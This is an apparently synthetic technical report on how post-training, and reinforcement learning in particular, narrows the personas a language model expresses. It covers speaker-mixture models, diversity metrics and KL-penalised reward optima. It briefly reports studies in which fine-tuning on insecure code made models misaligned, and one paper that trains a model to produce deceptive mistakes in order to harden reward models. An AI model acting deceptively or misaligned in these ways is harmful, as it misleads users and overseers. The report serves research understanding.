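# Measuring how reinforcement learning fine-tuning narrows the range of personas a language model expresses

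## Base models, post-training and personas

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible continuation of a text. Developers first train the network to predict text from a very large collection of documents, after which it can continue a legal brief, a forum argument or a children's story in a fitting voice. They then train it to answer questions and carry out requests as a single helpful assistant. Much of this later training uses reinforcement learning, which scores a model's outputs and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers have repeatedly found that the finished assistant writes less varied text than the model it came from. They need separate measurements to determine whether it also expresses fewer kinds of speaker and how much of any loss comes from reinforcement learning.

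### Predicting the next token

Language models process text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the network outputs a probability for every token that might come next. To generate text, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the network again (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023, *Role-Play with Large Language Models*). A base model is one that has been trained only to predict the next token, not to act as an assistant.

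Base models have no consistent way of answering a prompt. In the post-training textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B base model with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model names George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in a gambling law and calendar trivia about 2009, much as a scraped web page might. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant built on Llama 3.1, names Bush, gives his dates in office and stops.

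An accurate predictor of text has to use whatever the text so far reveals about its author, because authors differ. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) demonstrated this with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believed one set of propositions, a third believed another set, and a third believed everything in both, including the contradictions. Andreas generated 10,000 documents, each a list of ten propositions by a single author with no label for the author's type, and trained a small network on them. Of the documents the network then produced, 31% fitted the first type of author, 33% the second, and 36% only the third. A network that ignored authorship would have mixed the two sets and would seldom have produced ten propositions in a row from one of them. A simple classifier reading the network's internal state at the fifth token also recovered the author's type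 with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for the first type, 89% of what it generated followed that type's beliefs.

This is a toy example, and Andreas grants that real models infer their authors less cleanly; the models of 2022 still contradicted themselves within a paragraph. But he also cites some evidence from real text, a 2017 experiment in which a network learned to predict 82 million Amazon reviews without seeing the star ratings. One unit in the network tracked whether a reviewer was pleased, with 92% accuracy, and forcing that unit high or low changed the sentiment of the reviews the network wrote.

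### Personas and the mixture of speakers

In this report, a persona is a recognisable speaker or character, with traits, values and a manner, that a model's text expresses. Researchers use the word loosely. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2026) defines it more precisely as what persists across all the documents that come from one speaker. Under this definition, someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends can still have one persona, because the same values and ways of responding to a situation appear in both.

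Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, who study base models as stand-ins for human users, write the idea as an equation. Let c be the context, u the next utterance and z a possible speaker, including that speaker's beliefs, mood and goals. Then

p(u | c) = Σ p(u | c, z) × p(z | c), summed over all speakers z.

The probability of an utterance is the sum, over all speakers, of the probability that each speaker would produce it, weighted by how likely that speaker is to be the one talking. This sum assumes a finite list of speakers. The original formula uses an integral because speakers vary continuously.

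Suppose the reply to "What do you think of the new bypass?" could come from one of three people: a commuter, with probability 0.5, a shopkeeper on the old main road, with 0.3, or a resident whose garden now backs onto the traffic, with 0.2. If they would reply favourably with probabilities 0.8, 0.1 and 0.2, a favourable reply has probability 0.40 + 0.03 + 0.04, or 47%. If the reply begins "As someone who runs a bakery on the old road", the weights shift to perhaps 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02, and the probability of a favourable reply falls to about 12%. The opening changes who is probably speaking, but not how likely each person is to reply favourably.

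The training loss itself pushes a base model towards this mixture. The loss is the average of −log p(next token) over the corpus, and as Kang and colleagues point out, minimising it is the same as minimising the divergence between the model's distribution and the corpus's. In the ideal limit the two distributions are identical, so the model reproduces the corpus's mixture of speakers. The mixture weights reflect how much each kind of person writes in the places where developers collect text, so even a perfect base model could misrepresent the human population.

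The equation is close to a truism, because probability theory lets us split a distribution over speakers this way whatever happens inside the network. The empirical claim is that models represent something like z and use it, which Minder and colleagues rightly present as a hypothesis.

A base model need not settle on one speaker before it starts. Shanahan and colleagues compare this to a game of twenty questions in which the model is supposed to have thought of an object but has not chosen one. It only produces answers consistent with its earlier ones, so a player who asks it to regenerate the final reveal will sometimes get a different object that fits just as well. Similarly, each line of dialogue rules out some characters and leaves others possible. Kang and colleagues argue that a prompt listing a few demographic traits describes a very large number of people, so the model is not at fault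 if two runs invent conflicting further details.

A base model can already act as a crude assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes the older method, in which developers format the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", add sample conversations before it (fourteen in one 2021 version), and have the base model write the Assistant's next turn. The prompt alone produces the assistant's behavior, by making a helpful respondent the most likely speaker.

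### What each kind of post-training rewards

Post-training is all the training after text prediction. It changes the network's parameters, whereas the dialogue prompt changed only its input. Post-training uses four main methods.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to imitate example answers. It uses requests paired with good replies and keeps the pretraining objective of raising the probability of each next token, with no separate reward. Lambert notes that developers normally leave the request's tokens out of the loss, in SFT and later stages, so the model practises only the assistant's side of the conversation. OpenAI's InstructGPT, the 2022 model that set the early pattern, used about 10,000 examples, mostly written by people, while Tülu 3 used about a million, mostly written by other models.

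Direct preference optimisation (DPO) learns from comparisons. For a request x, a person or another model has marked one answer, y⁺, as better than another, y⁻. Write π for the model in training, π₀ for a frozen copy of it from before this stage, and σ for the function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. DPO minimises

−log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] ).

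Training rewards the model for making the better answer more probable relative to the worse one than it was at the start, and the constant β controls how strongly the frozen copy constrains the model. The objective depends only on the margin between the two answers, so it does not directly constrain the many answers that appear in no pair.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses the same kind of comparisons but puts a second model in between. This reward model gives any answer a score r, and developers fit it so that the probability of y⁺ beating y⁻ equals σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ). A lead of one point means a 73% chance of being preferred. The language model then writes its own answers to a fresh set of requests, the reward model scores each answer as a whole, and the training maximises

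average r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model has moved from its starting point. InstructGPT used 33,000 prompts for the comparisons and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. DPO, as Lambert explains, solves the same optimisation problem with fewer parts. Of all the methods these two bear most directly on persona, since people who compare two answers are often judging manner, and Lambert credits RLHF with the warm, reliable tone that users now expect.

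Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with a program that checks answers to problems, such as sums with known results or coding tasks with unit tests. The model writes several attempts at each problem. A correct attempt gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0, and the update makes the correct attempts more likely. Developers may repeat this hundreds of times over the same problems. The reward doesn't depend on which persona seems to be talking, but a persona can still become more common if it happens to accompany correct answers, because the update reinforces everything about a successful attempt.

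Tülu 3 runs SFT, then preference training, then RLVR. Other recipes are more complicated. DeepSeek's R1 starts with SFT on reasoning samples, followed by a long RLVR run, a second round of SFT on about 800,000 examples filtered largely from the model's own output, and a final round of reinforcement learning that mixes checked answers and preference scores. By 2026 several developers were training specialist models with reinforcement learning and then distilling them into one.

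### What should happen to the mixture

A post-trained assistant answers the bypass question as a fourth speaker, an AI that has no stake in the road and sets out the considerations on each side. The base model gave this character little probability, but after post-training p(z | c) is mostly concentrated on it for almost any ordinary context. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) attributes the character to a combination of processes, including SFT, RLHF and training against a written specification. Some researchers think post-training selects and refines a character the base model could already produce, a view that Marks and colleagues call the persona selection model.

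It is less clear how much of its influence the context loses. Kang and colleagues hold that the personality part of z becomes largely independent of c, so the context determines only things like the speaker's goals. A weaker version of this view treats the assistant as a strong prior. By Bayes' rule, p(z | c) is proportional to p(c | z) × p(z). If post-training makes the assistant a thousand times likelier than some other character before any context is read, and each word of context is twice as likely under that other character, the two become about equally likely after ten words. *The Assistant as a Privileged Persona* (2026) reports a similar pattern. The researchers gave a model in its assistant setting text generated under a different role, and measured how improbable each token was under the model. This improbability started well above the baseline and fell as evidence for another speaker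 accumulated, which suggests that context still influences the persona but that more of it is needed.

Text can also become more uniform without a change of speaker. If the assistant answers the same question in nearly the same words each time, the narrowing is in p(u | c, z). Counting distinct outputs does not distinguish this from a narrower range of speakers.

### What a comparison with a base model measures

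Most studies in this field measure the difference between a base model and the finished assistant made from it. That difference is the effect of all of post-training (the example answers, preference pairs, rewards and conversational format), so it cannot be attributed to reinforcement learning alone, though people often describe it that way. Outsiders cannot list the post-training stages of the leading commercial models, because the developers have not published full recipes.

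Besides separating the training stages, a study needs to separate the method used in each stage from the data. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, object that earlier work attributed the collapse to particular algorithms, DPO in one study and SFT in another, without making this separation. SFT on the output of two teacher models may affect variety quite differently from SFT on a broad collection, even though the algorithm is the same.

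The best material for separating these is the Allen Institute for AI's *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025), a family of models released with the data and intermediate checkpoints for every stage. Karouzos and colleagues report that, in the 7-billion-parameter "Think" line, SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning traces, DPO about 200,000 pairs and reinforcement learning about 105,000 prompts. The "Instruct" line follows the same sequence of methods with different data, but its SFT starts from the Think model's SFT checkpoint, so the two lines are not independent. A further set of models, RL-Zero, is trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. This is the closest available to a clean test, but the rewards are verifiable, so it provides evidence about RLVR but not about RLHF.

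Some base models have already been trained on assistant-like text, so a comparison that starts from one may understate how far the finished model has moved from a plain predictor of human text. Olmo 3's developers deliberately mixed instructions and reasoning traces into the base model's "midtraining", a phase of 100 billion tokens that comes before any post-training. They did so because, in a trial, the average score on their base-model tests was 50.7 with that material and 48.8 without it. In their experiments, Minder and colleagues go much further and insert an assistant's first-person reflections into about a tenth of the documents from the start of training.

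## Four things that "range of personas" can mean

After choosing two models, researchers still have to decide what to compare. Suppose a base model answers ordinary questions in many voices and the assistant made from it answers in one. Training may have left the other voices available on request, or erased them. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) draws the same distinction for models fine-tuned on harmful data. The assistant may move towards a darker character, its repertoire of characters may degrade, or both may happen. When a prompt requests characters, models may also differ in how distinct they make them and how steadily they keep to each one.

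### Definitions

A model's default spread is the variety of personas in its answers to ordinary prompts, which include no request for a character. To measure it, an experimenter samples answers, has a judge assign each one to a persona, and computes the variety from each persona's share of the answers.

The reachable range is the set of personas the model expresses convincingly when prompted to. Measuring it requires a list of personas, a prompt for each, and a pass mark, such as a judge recognising the persona in 80% of answers. If the model fails with one prompt, a different prompt might still bring out the persona.

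Separation is how differently the model behaves under different requested personas, and consistency is how steadily it keeps to one. Costa and Vicente measure both with a questionnaire. The model plays each of 100 personas (one is a senior tour guide specialising in Himalayan flora), rates 30 moral statements from 0 to 5, and repeats every answer ten times. Write μ(p, q) for the mean rating that persona p gives question q, and σ(p, q) for the standard deviation of the ten repeats. Then

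S = the standard deviation of μ(p, q) across personas, averaged over questions

R = 1 / (the average of σ(p, q) over all personas and questions).

A higher S means more separation, and a higher R means more consistency. Repeating questions in fresh conversations doesn't measure drift within a long one, so a full test of consistency must also repeat them at later turns. Expected calibration error measures calibration, which is distinct from all of these quantities.

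### Four casts of actors

A measurement of default spread cannot show whether a model has lost its other characters. Imagine two actors who appear as themselves every night unless the director gives them a part. Both have the smallest possible default spread. The first can play anyone, and his reachable range, separation and consistency are high. The second has forgotten all his other parts and, when cast as Hamlet, speaks the lines as himself. On nights when neither is given a part, nobody could tell them apart.

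Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, give this warning about their own figures. They sort replies to people seeking advice into five stances: support, challenge, neutral practical help, and the failed versions of support and of challenge. This is a looser use of "persona", since one speaker can take all five. They also tried to bring out a missing stance. In 77 situations where the top-rated human reply had challenged the person asking, Olmo 3's 7-billion-parameter Instruct model produced a constructive challenge at least once in six attempts only 7.9% of the time. When the prompt also described the tone and approach of the human reply, the rate rose to 21.7%. The model could therefore produce some of the missing behavior with a more detailed prompt, though most attempts still failed.

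The reachable range can also shrink on its own. Suppose the actor can no longer play a clown, but plays a convincing drunk whenever the director asks for one. He can play one fewer part, but his performances differ from each other as much as before, and he stays in character as steadily.

Separation can increase on its own if the personas in a cast become exaggerated. The miser becomes more miserly and the saint saintlier, while both remain recognisable and steady. If this goes far enough, the personas differ only by stereotype. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, found this exaggeration when they gave eight post-trained models 1,144 personas, each built from 26 attributes. One of the models, Qwen3-32B, followed its instructions closely, with a rank correlation of 0.94 between the personality traits it was told to express and those it did express. But personas with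 a high level of a trait were, on average, 13.7 standard deviations from those with a low level. Xiao and colleagues compare this with human group differences of 0.1 to 0.5, which is a harsh comparison because those groups aren't selected for the trait itself. The top and bottom thirds of a normal distribution would be about four standard deviations apart by the same formula, which is still less than a third of the model's gap.

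To detect stereotyping directly, they compute R², the share of the variance in answers that a single attribute, such as political ideology, explains. Among people this share is usually small, because members of the same group differ from one another. If the personas were pure stereotypes, it would approach 1. On 131 moral dilemmas, ideology explained at most 0.5% of the variance in any model, so the models were not stereotyping personas by ideology on these dilemmas.

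A persona lacks consistency when its ratings vary. If they vary equally in every direction, the persona's average rating stays the same, so R falls while S does not change. Costa and Vicente found that S and R moved in opposite directions after supervised fine-tuning on insecure code, with S rising by 70% and R falling by 75% on average across four models. Much of the inconsistency seems to come from fine-tuning of any kind, because R also fell by 60% in models trained on secure code. The higher S reflects cruder personas rather than richer ones, since GPT-4o gave 19% of its ratings at the two ends of the scale before the insecure-code training and 73% after it.

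### Counting personas

The usual measure of default spread starts from Shannon entropy. If persona i accounts for a share pᵢ of the answers, the effective number is

N = exp( −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ ).

Five equally common personas give N = 5, and a single persona gives N = 1. Suppose a base model's answers divide among five personas in shares of 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10%. The entropy is 0.361 + 0.347 + 0.322 + 0.285 + 0.230 = 1.544, and N is about 4.7. If post-training changes the shares to 90, 4, 3, 2 and 1%, the entropy falls to 0.453 and N to about 1.6. All five personas still occur, but the answers are less varied than if they were split evenly between two personas.

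The inverse Simpson index is 1 / Σ pᵢ², where the sum of squares is the probability that two answers drawn at random come from the same persona. That probability is 0.225 for the first set of shares and 0.813 for the second, so the index is about 4.4 for the first and 1.2 for the second. These values are somewhat lower than the entropy-based ones because squaring gives small shares very little weight. In the second set, the four minor personas supply 10% of the answers and 79% of the entropy, but only 0.4% of the sum of squares.

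Both measures belong to the Hill numbers, a family of measures from ecology that differ in how much weight they give to rare types. The plain count, at one end of the family, is 5 in both cases. The measure at the other end, 1 divided by the largest share, is 3.3 in the first case and 1.1 in the second. *Entropy and Diversity* (Leinster, 2020) recommends plotting the whole family, because a scientist free to choose one member may choose the one that suits the conclusion. The inverse Simpson index is adequate for studying the personas users usually meet. Studying rare personas requires the effective number or the count, and many sampled answers, because a persona with a 1% share is absent from 37% of sets of 100 answers.

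*Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) points out that these numbers ignore how similar the types are. A stern teacher and a strict headmaster count as two personas, just as a teacher and a pirate would. The Vendi score computes an effective number from the similarities between outputs, but it is then affected by everything the similarity measure picks up, including topic and style. An effective number also doesn't record which personas occur, so it could stay at 3 even if training replaced all of them.

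Pooling also affects the result. Kumar and colleagues pool one reply per situation over more than a thousand situations, so a model that always chose the stance that fit the situation and one that chose at random could have the same effective number. Drawing many answers to each prompt, as Karouzos and colleagues did, distinguishes the two, because only the random model's stance varies when the situation stays the same.

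### Variety between personas and within each

When prompts do request personas, the total variety of answers has two sources: the personas differ, and each varies from one attempt to the next. Entropy separates them exactly. The entropy of all the answers together equals the average entropy under each persona plus the mutual information between persona and answer, which measures how much knowing one tells about the other. Taking exponentials turns the sum into a product:

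total effective number = within part × between part.

The between part ranges from 1, when all personas answer alike, to the number of personas, when no two share an answer. In the ecological terms of *How to partition diversity* (2014), it is an effective number of distinct subcommunities. One reason to prefer the exponential of entropy to the inverse Simpson index is that it divides into independent within and between parts. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) cites a proof that no other measure meeting the usual axioms does this.

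In this example, four personas are asked about the bypass equally often, and there are four possible answers. Each persona has its own favourite answer, and two models differ in how often they give that answer when playing the persona.

| Model | Favourite answer | Each other answer | Total | Within | Between |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 97% | 1% | 4.0 | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| B | 52% | 16% | 4.0 | 3.4 | 1.2 |

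Each model uses all four answers equally often overall, so a single diversity score would be the same for both. But someone guessing the persona from one answer would be right 97% of the time with model A and 52% with model B. Model B's between part is small even though every persona still prefers a different answer. Unlike the between part, S compares only the average answers and leaves out the scatter around them, so a study of separation should report both.

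For numerical features, a similar measure is the intra-class correlation, the share of variance that comes from differences between personas. Xiao and colleagues had each persona introduce itself three times and measured features such as vocabulary and hedging. The correlation averaged 0.51 for Qwen3-4B and 0.17 for the role-play model MiniMax-M2-Her. Local dimension, coverage and the Hopkins statistic describe the shape of a simulated population. By local dimension, MiniMax-M2-Her's introductions looked the richest of all, but 83% of their variation was noise between attempts. Qwen3-4B's personas were more consistent partly because it wrote to a template. After names and numbers were removed, 13.6% of its introductions had the same opening sentence.

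### What looks like persona range and is not

Varied wording is the feature most often mistaken for a range of personas. On a story-writing task, Karouzos and colleagues found that an index of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the Olmo 3 base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while the average distance in meaning between stories fell from 0.54 to 0.20. A phrase count alone would have shown a large gain in variety. In *More Is Not More*, Yao (2026) avoids this problem by using a language model to extract the separate opinions from each response before measuring distances. The extraction drops hedges, factual statements and the persona's descriptions of itself. Human annotators accepted 98.2% of a sample of the extracted opinions. The method is better for measuring variety in views than in manner of speaking, because it discards much of what makes a voice recognisable.

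Some of the variety in a model's outputs consists of errors. Karouzos and colleagues compared the diversity of all answers with that of the correct answers alone. On a test of following checkable instructions, 83% of the loss of diversity remained among correct answers, but on a set of short Python problems only 38% did, and the rest came from removing mistakes. Personas can't be marked correct or incorrect, but errors can still inflate their measured variety. A base model that drifts from a question about a president into calendar trivia is not expressing a second persona, but a judge that must pick a persona for every output will count one. Judges therefore need a category for text with no coherent speaker.

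Sampling temperature changes the variety of outputs without changing the model. The program divides the logarithms of the token probabilities by the temperature and rescales them, so if two possible tokens have probabilities of 90% and 10% at temperature 1, they have 96% and 4% at 0.7. Temperature can still have little effect on the opinions a model expresses. Yao found that raising it from 0.7 to 1.0 made a negligible difference across seven chat models, while a one-sentence occupation such as "You are an elementary school teacher" raised diversity about 2.5 times as much as the best of the simple techniques tested. Those models were all post-trained, and a base model may respond more strongly to temperature because it spreads more probability over alternatives.

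A model may also decline a part it could play. Xiao and colleagues report that HER-32B, a model trained for role-play, sometimes refused personas with an intellectual disability, citing policies against stereotyping. It also refused to play a neurotic, disagreeable accountant with no education, calling the persona contradictory. Scoring refusals as failures would understate what the model can express, while dropping them would hide a limit on what users can get, so a study should count them separately. A model that can't follow the response format can also appear to have lost a persona. Costa and Vicente checked for this by having three versions of GPT-4o, including one trained on insecure code, look up numbers in a table under the questionnaire's response rules. All three gave 300 correct answers out of 300.

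### What a fair comparison holds fixed

The prompt is the hardest thing to hold fixed. A base model given a bare instruction may continue the instruction instead of obeying it. Xiao and colleagues left base models out because a failure to role-play might reflect only the lack of instruction training. Kumar and colleagues gave the base model a question-and-answer template and the later checkpoints their chat formats, and they acknowledge that their comparison measures training and format together. An experimenter can at least run the trained model in both formats to see how much the format alone changes the results. To measure reachable range, the base model should get a document that establishes the speaker, such as an interview or a biography, since it normally infers the speaker from the text it is given.

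Temperature should match as well, but matching it can bias the comparison. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at 0.6, although the developers recommend 1.0 for the base model. This probably made the base model look less varied than it is in ordinary use, and so understated the loss of variety. Reporting results at both the matched and the recommended settings would show how much the choice of temperature affects the measured loss.

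The number of samples matters because larger samples turn up more types. Yao's three ways of running a simulation produced 20, 60 and 15 responses per question, so for measures that depend on sample size he repeatedly drew random subsets the size of the smallest group and averaged the results. He also estimated a noise floor by splitting the output of one condition into random halves. About 30% of the opinion clusters in one half had no match in the other, just by chance. Finding 30% of personas "missing" from one of two models would therefore not be evidence that the models differ.

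The choice of judge can reverse the conclusion about whether the default spread shrinks. Kumar and colleagues had three language models classify the same replies from Olmo 3's base and final Instruct models. With GPT-5.4-nano as judge, the effective number of stances fell from 3.73 to 2.33. With Gemma-4-31B-it it rose from 2.48 to 3.01, and with Qwen3.5-27B from 2.72 to 3.05. The judges disagreed mostly on the base model's replies. Gemma labelled 72% of them as failed support and GPT-5.4-nano only 41%, so by Gemma's labels the base model was already concentrated. Whether support counts as failed depends on a score for how well the reply respects the reader's agency and the facts, and even GPT-5.4-nano matched one author's manual scores only 47% of the time. By all three judges' labels, constructive support became much more common after post-training, so the change in the favoured stance is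 well supported.

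## Why training on rewards concentrates behaviour

Because the choice of judge can reverse a finding about variety, it helps to know what reward training should do in principle. The training objective has an exact solution, and we can work out when that solution is narrow with simple arithmetic.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

Written out for a single request, the RLHF objective is the following sum, where r(y) is the reward of answer y and π₀ is the frozen starting copy, here called the reference model:

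objective = Σ π(y) [ r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) ], summed over all answers.

Because r(y) equals β log exp(r(y)/β), the reward can move inside the logarithm:

objective = −β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / [ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) ] ).

The terms π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't sum to 1, so call their sum Z and divide by it. This gives a proper distribution, π*(y) = π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z, and the objective becomes

objective = β log Z − β × KL(π ‖ π*).

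Z does not depend on π, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise. The objective therefore has exactly one maximum, at π = π*. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives this proof, but the result is much older. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the result as Bayes' rule, with the reference model as the prior and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

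Z cancels when we compare two answers, a and b:

π*(a) / π*(b) = π₀(a) / π₀(b) × exp( (r(a) − r(b)) / β ).

Suppose two correct answers earn the same reward, and the reference model is nine times as likely to give the first as the second. The exponential is then 1, so the optimum keeps the 9 to 1 ratio whatever the value of β. The share of wrong answers falls. If the reference model gives the two correct answers 45% and 5% of the time and wrong answers the other 50%, a reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, with β = 0.2, moves the shares to 89.4%, 9.9% and 0.7%.

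If the two answers start with equal shares but one's reward is 0.1 higher, training with β = 0.02 makes the ratio of their shares exp(5), or about 148 to 1. The higher-reward answer then gets about 99.3%. It would get only 73% with β = 0.1 and 52% with β = 1.

When both the starting shares and the rewards differ, β determines which answer ends up more common. If one answer starts behind another by 9 to 1 but earns 0.1 more reward, the two end up equally common at β = 0.1 / log 9, or about 0.046. Above that value the initially more common answer stays ahead, and below it the higher-reward answer overtakes it. Their shares are similar only in a narrow range of β around that value.

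The reference model is often the SFT model rather than the base model. The ratios that reinforcement learning preserves then come from the SFT model and reflect any narrowing that SFT caused.

### Whether the objective is narrow by design

Mode collapse occurs when a model concentrates on one or a few of the good answers available. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) argues that the objective itself specifies this outcome under common settings, though many treat it as a failure of optimisation. Even a perfect optimiser with unlimited computing power would produce it. The paper counts a solution as diverse only if every high-reward answer has a high probability, and the formula prevents this in two ways. When the penalty is weak, small differences in reward become enormous differences in probability. At β = 0.001, which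 the paper describes as a commonly used value, a reward gap of 0.1 favours the better answer by about 10⁴³ to 1. When rewards are equal, an answer that was rare in the reference model stays rare relative to the others, and lowering β doesn't change this.

They also reject a popular explanation, that behaviour concentrates because of the direction of the KL divergence. The usual penalty is the "reverse" divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀). Textbooks describe it as mode-seeking because a single bell curve fitted to a two-humped distribution using reverse KL settles on one hump, whereas a curve fitted using "forward" KL stretches over both. On this basis, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) blame reverse KL for losses of variety in RLVR and propose other divergences.

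GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the bell curve has to choose only because it has one hump. A model flexible enough to represent both can match the target under either divergence. Reversing the penalty in reward training also changes the target itself, to

π*(y) = β π₀(y) / (Λ − r(y)),

where Λ is a constant above the highest reward, set so that the probabilities sum to 1. Equal rewards still leave the reference model's ratios unchanged, so the 9 to 1 preference survives here too. In the example with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.02, the favoured answer takes 91% instead of 99.3%. The direction does matter more when β is very small, though. At β = 0.001 the forward penalty leaves the weaker answer about 0.5%, which is small but vastly more than one part in 10⁴³.

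The reply also depends on the model being able to match its target. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a model that can't. With rewards of 1 and 0, the ideal solution approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out as β shrinks, and this filtered model may be quite varied. To reproduce it, a network must get the probabilities right at every point where correct answers diverge. Writing the same correct answer every time is much easier, since the network only has to favour one token at each position. If no reachable setting of the network matches the filtered model, a small β pushes training towards whichever setting is most often correct, which is likely to be concentrated. The paper's prediction is qualitative, but it partly restores the case for the mode-seeking explanation.

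An experiment by GX-Chen and colleagues suggests that the ideal optimum does not fully explain this concentration. They trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing only one number, in most cases 1, which the base model favoured. The runs that ended on 2 cannot have reached the optimum, which would have kept 1 more likely than 2.

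The proposed remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), raises the reward of good answers that the reference model rarely gives, by just enough to offset their lower probability. In the 9 to 1 example with β = 0.02, the rarer answer would get an extra 0.044. Many of the MARA runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. Results on open-ended chat were more mixed. The average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.0 for the untrained model, 3.9 to 4.0 after two standard algorithms, and 4.1 or 4.6 with MARA, depending on the direction of the penalty. But diversity of meaning fell from 0.220 to between 0.186 and 0.193 under every method, including MARA.

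### Possible answers and useful variety

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses the same formula to reach a seemingly opposite conclusion. It trains a model to write deceptive mistakes and proves that the KL penalty used in training prevents mode collapse. The exponential in the formula is never zero, so any answer the reference model could give remains possible at the optimum.

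The proof is correct, but it defines collapse as some answers having exactly zero probability. In the example with β = 0.02, the disfavoured answer keeps a probability of 0.67%. About half of all sets of 100 samples would not contain it, and the effective number of answers is 1.04, although both answers are still possible. At β = 0.001, the disfavoured answer would in practice never appear. Juneja and colleagues acknowledge that the optimum concentrates on the highest-reward answers as the penalty weakens.

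A small probability still matters if a prompt can raise it. If each word of context doubles the odds, as in the earlier Bayesian example, eight words are enough to overcome odds of 148 to 1 against, but odds of 10⁴³ to 1 would take more than 140. The guarantee is therefore more relevant to the reachable range than to the default spread, though its value for the reachable range still depends on β.

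### Training without a penalty

Many developers leave the penalty out. *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) describes training with β = 0 as one of the common approaches for verifiable tasks. Other runs include a penalty that doesn't work as stated, because programs can't compute the KL divergence over all possible texts and have to estimate it from samples. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined two common estimators, each either subtracted from the reward or added to the training loss. Only one of the four combinations gives the correct gradient on average. Another gives an average gradient of zero, so in expectation the model trains as if β were 0. The version popularised by GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm that scores each answer against others sampled for the same request, has an effect but does not optimise the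 stated objective. A published β therefore doesn't reliably show how closely a model was held to its reference.

*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) proves that when every correct answer earns a reward of 1 and there is no penalty, any distribution over the correct answers is optimal, including one that puts all the probability on a single answer. How varied the model's answers end up therefore depends on the path that training takes.

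Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse that path in a simplified model with one adjustable score per answer. Let pᵢ be the probability of answer i, and let its advantage aᵢ be its reward minus the current average reward. Under gradient ascent,

rate of change of log(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢ aᵢ − pⱼ aⱼ.

Each answer's push is multiplied by its own probability, so a common answer gains on a rare one even when both earn the same reward. In the earlier example, two correct answers have shares of 45% and 5%, and a wrong one has 50%. The average reward is 0.5, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.5, but their pushes are 0.225 and 0.025. If we follow the equation forward until the wrong answer has fallen to 1%, the ratio between the correct answers grows from 9:1 to about 80:1. With a working KL penalty, the optimal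 policy would keep that ratio at 9:1.

Sinha and colleagues go too far in calling this collapse inevitable regardless of regularisation. A KL penalty adds a term that the equation leaves out. The drift also requires some of the model's answers to earn less reward than others. If every answer earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero, and so is the average update. The drift slows as wrong answers become rare, and a run that stops early will keep some variety.

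The proposed correction divides each reward by its answer's current probability. This cancels the multiplier, so the stable distribution becomes proportional to reward. Two correct answers with equal rewards would each get half the probability, however unequal their initial probabilities, and answers with rewards of 1.0 and 0.9 would get 53% and 47%. In practice, the algorithm samples a group of answers and divides each reward by the answer's frequency in the group. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO put most of its probability on one region, while the corrected version spread probability across all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid, the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

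The correction is harder to apply to conversation. A program can easily detect when two runs end in the same grid cell, but two free-text replies are almost never identical. If every reply in a group is unique, they all have the same frequency and the correction has no effect. Someone would first have to decide which replies count as the same, for instance by having a judge sort them into personas.

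### Typicality bias

Human preferences can narrow a model further, even where the KL optimum would have kept its ratios. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that people who compare answers favour familiar, predictable text, apart from how good it is. They cite psychological findings that people tend to like what they have met before and to trust what is easy to read. They call this preference typicality bias, and model the reward as

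r(y) = true quality of y + α log π₀(y),

with the reference model's own probability standing in for familiarity. Substituting this into the KL optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y)^γ × exp( true quality / β ), where γ = 1 + α/β.

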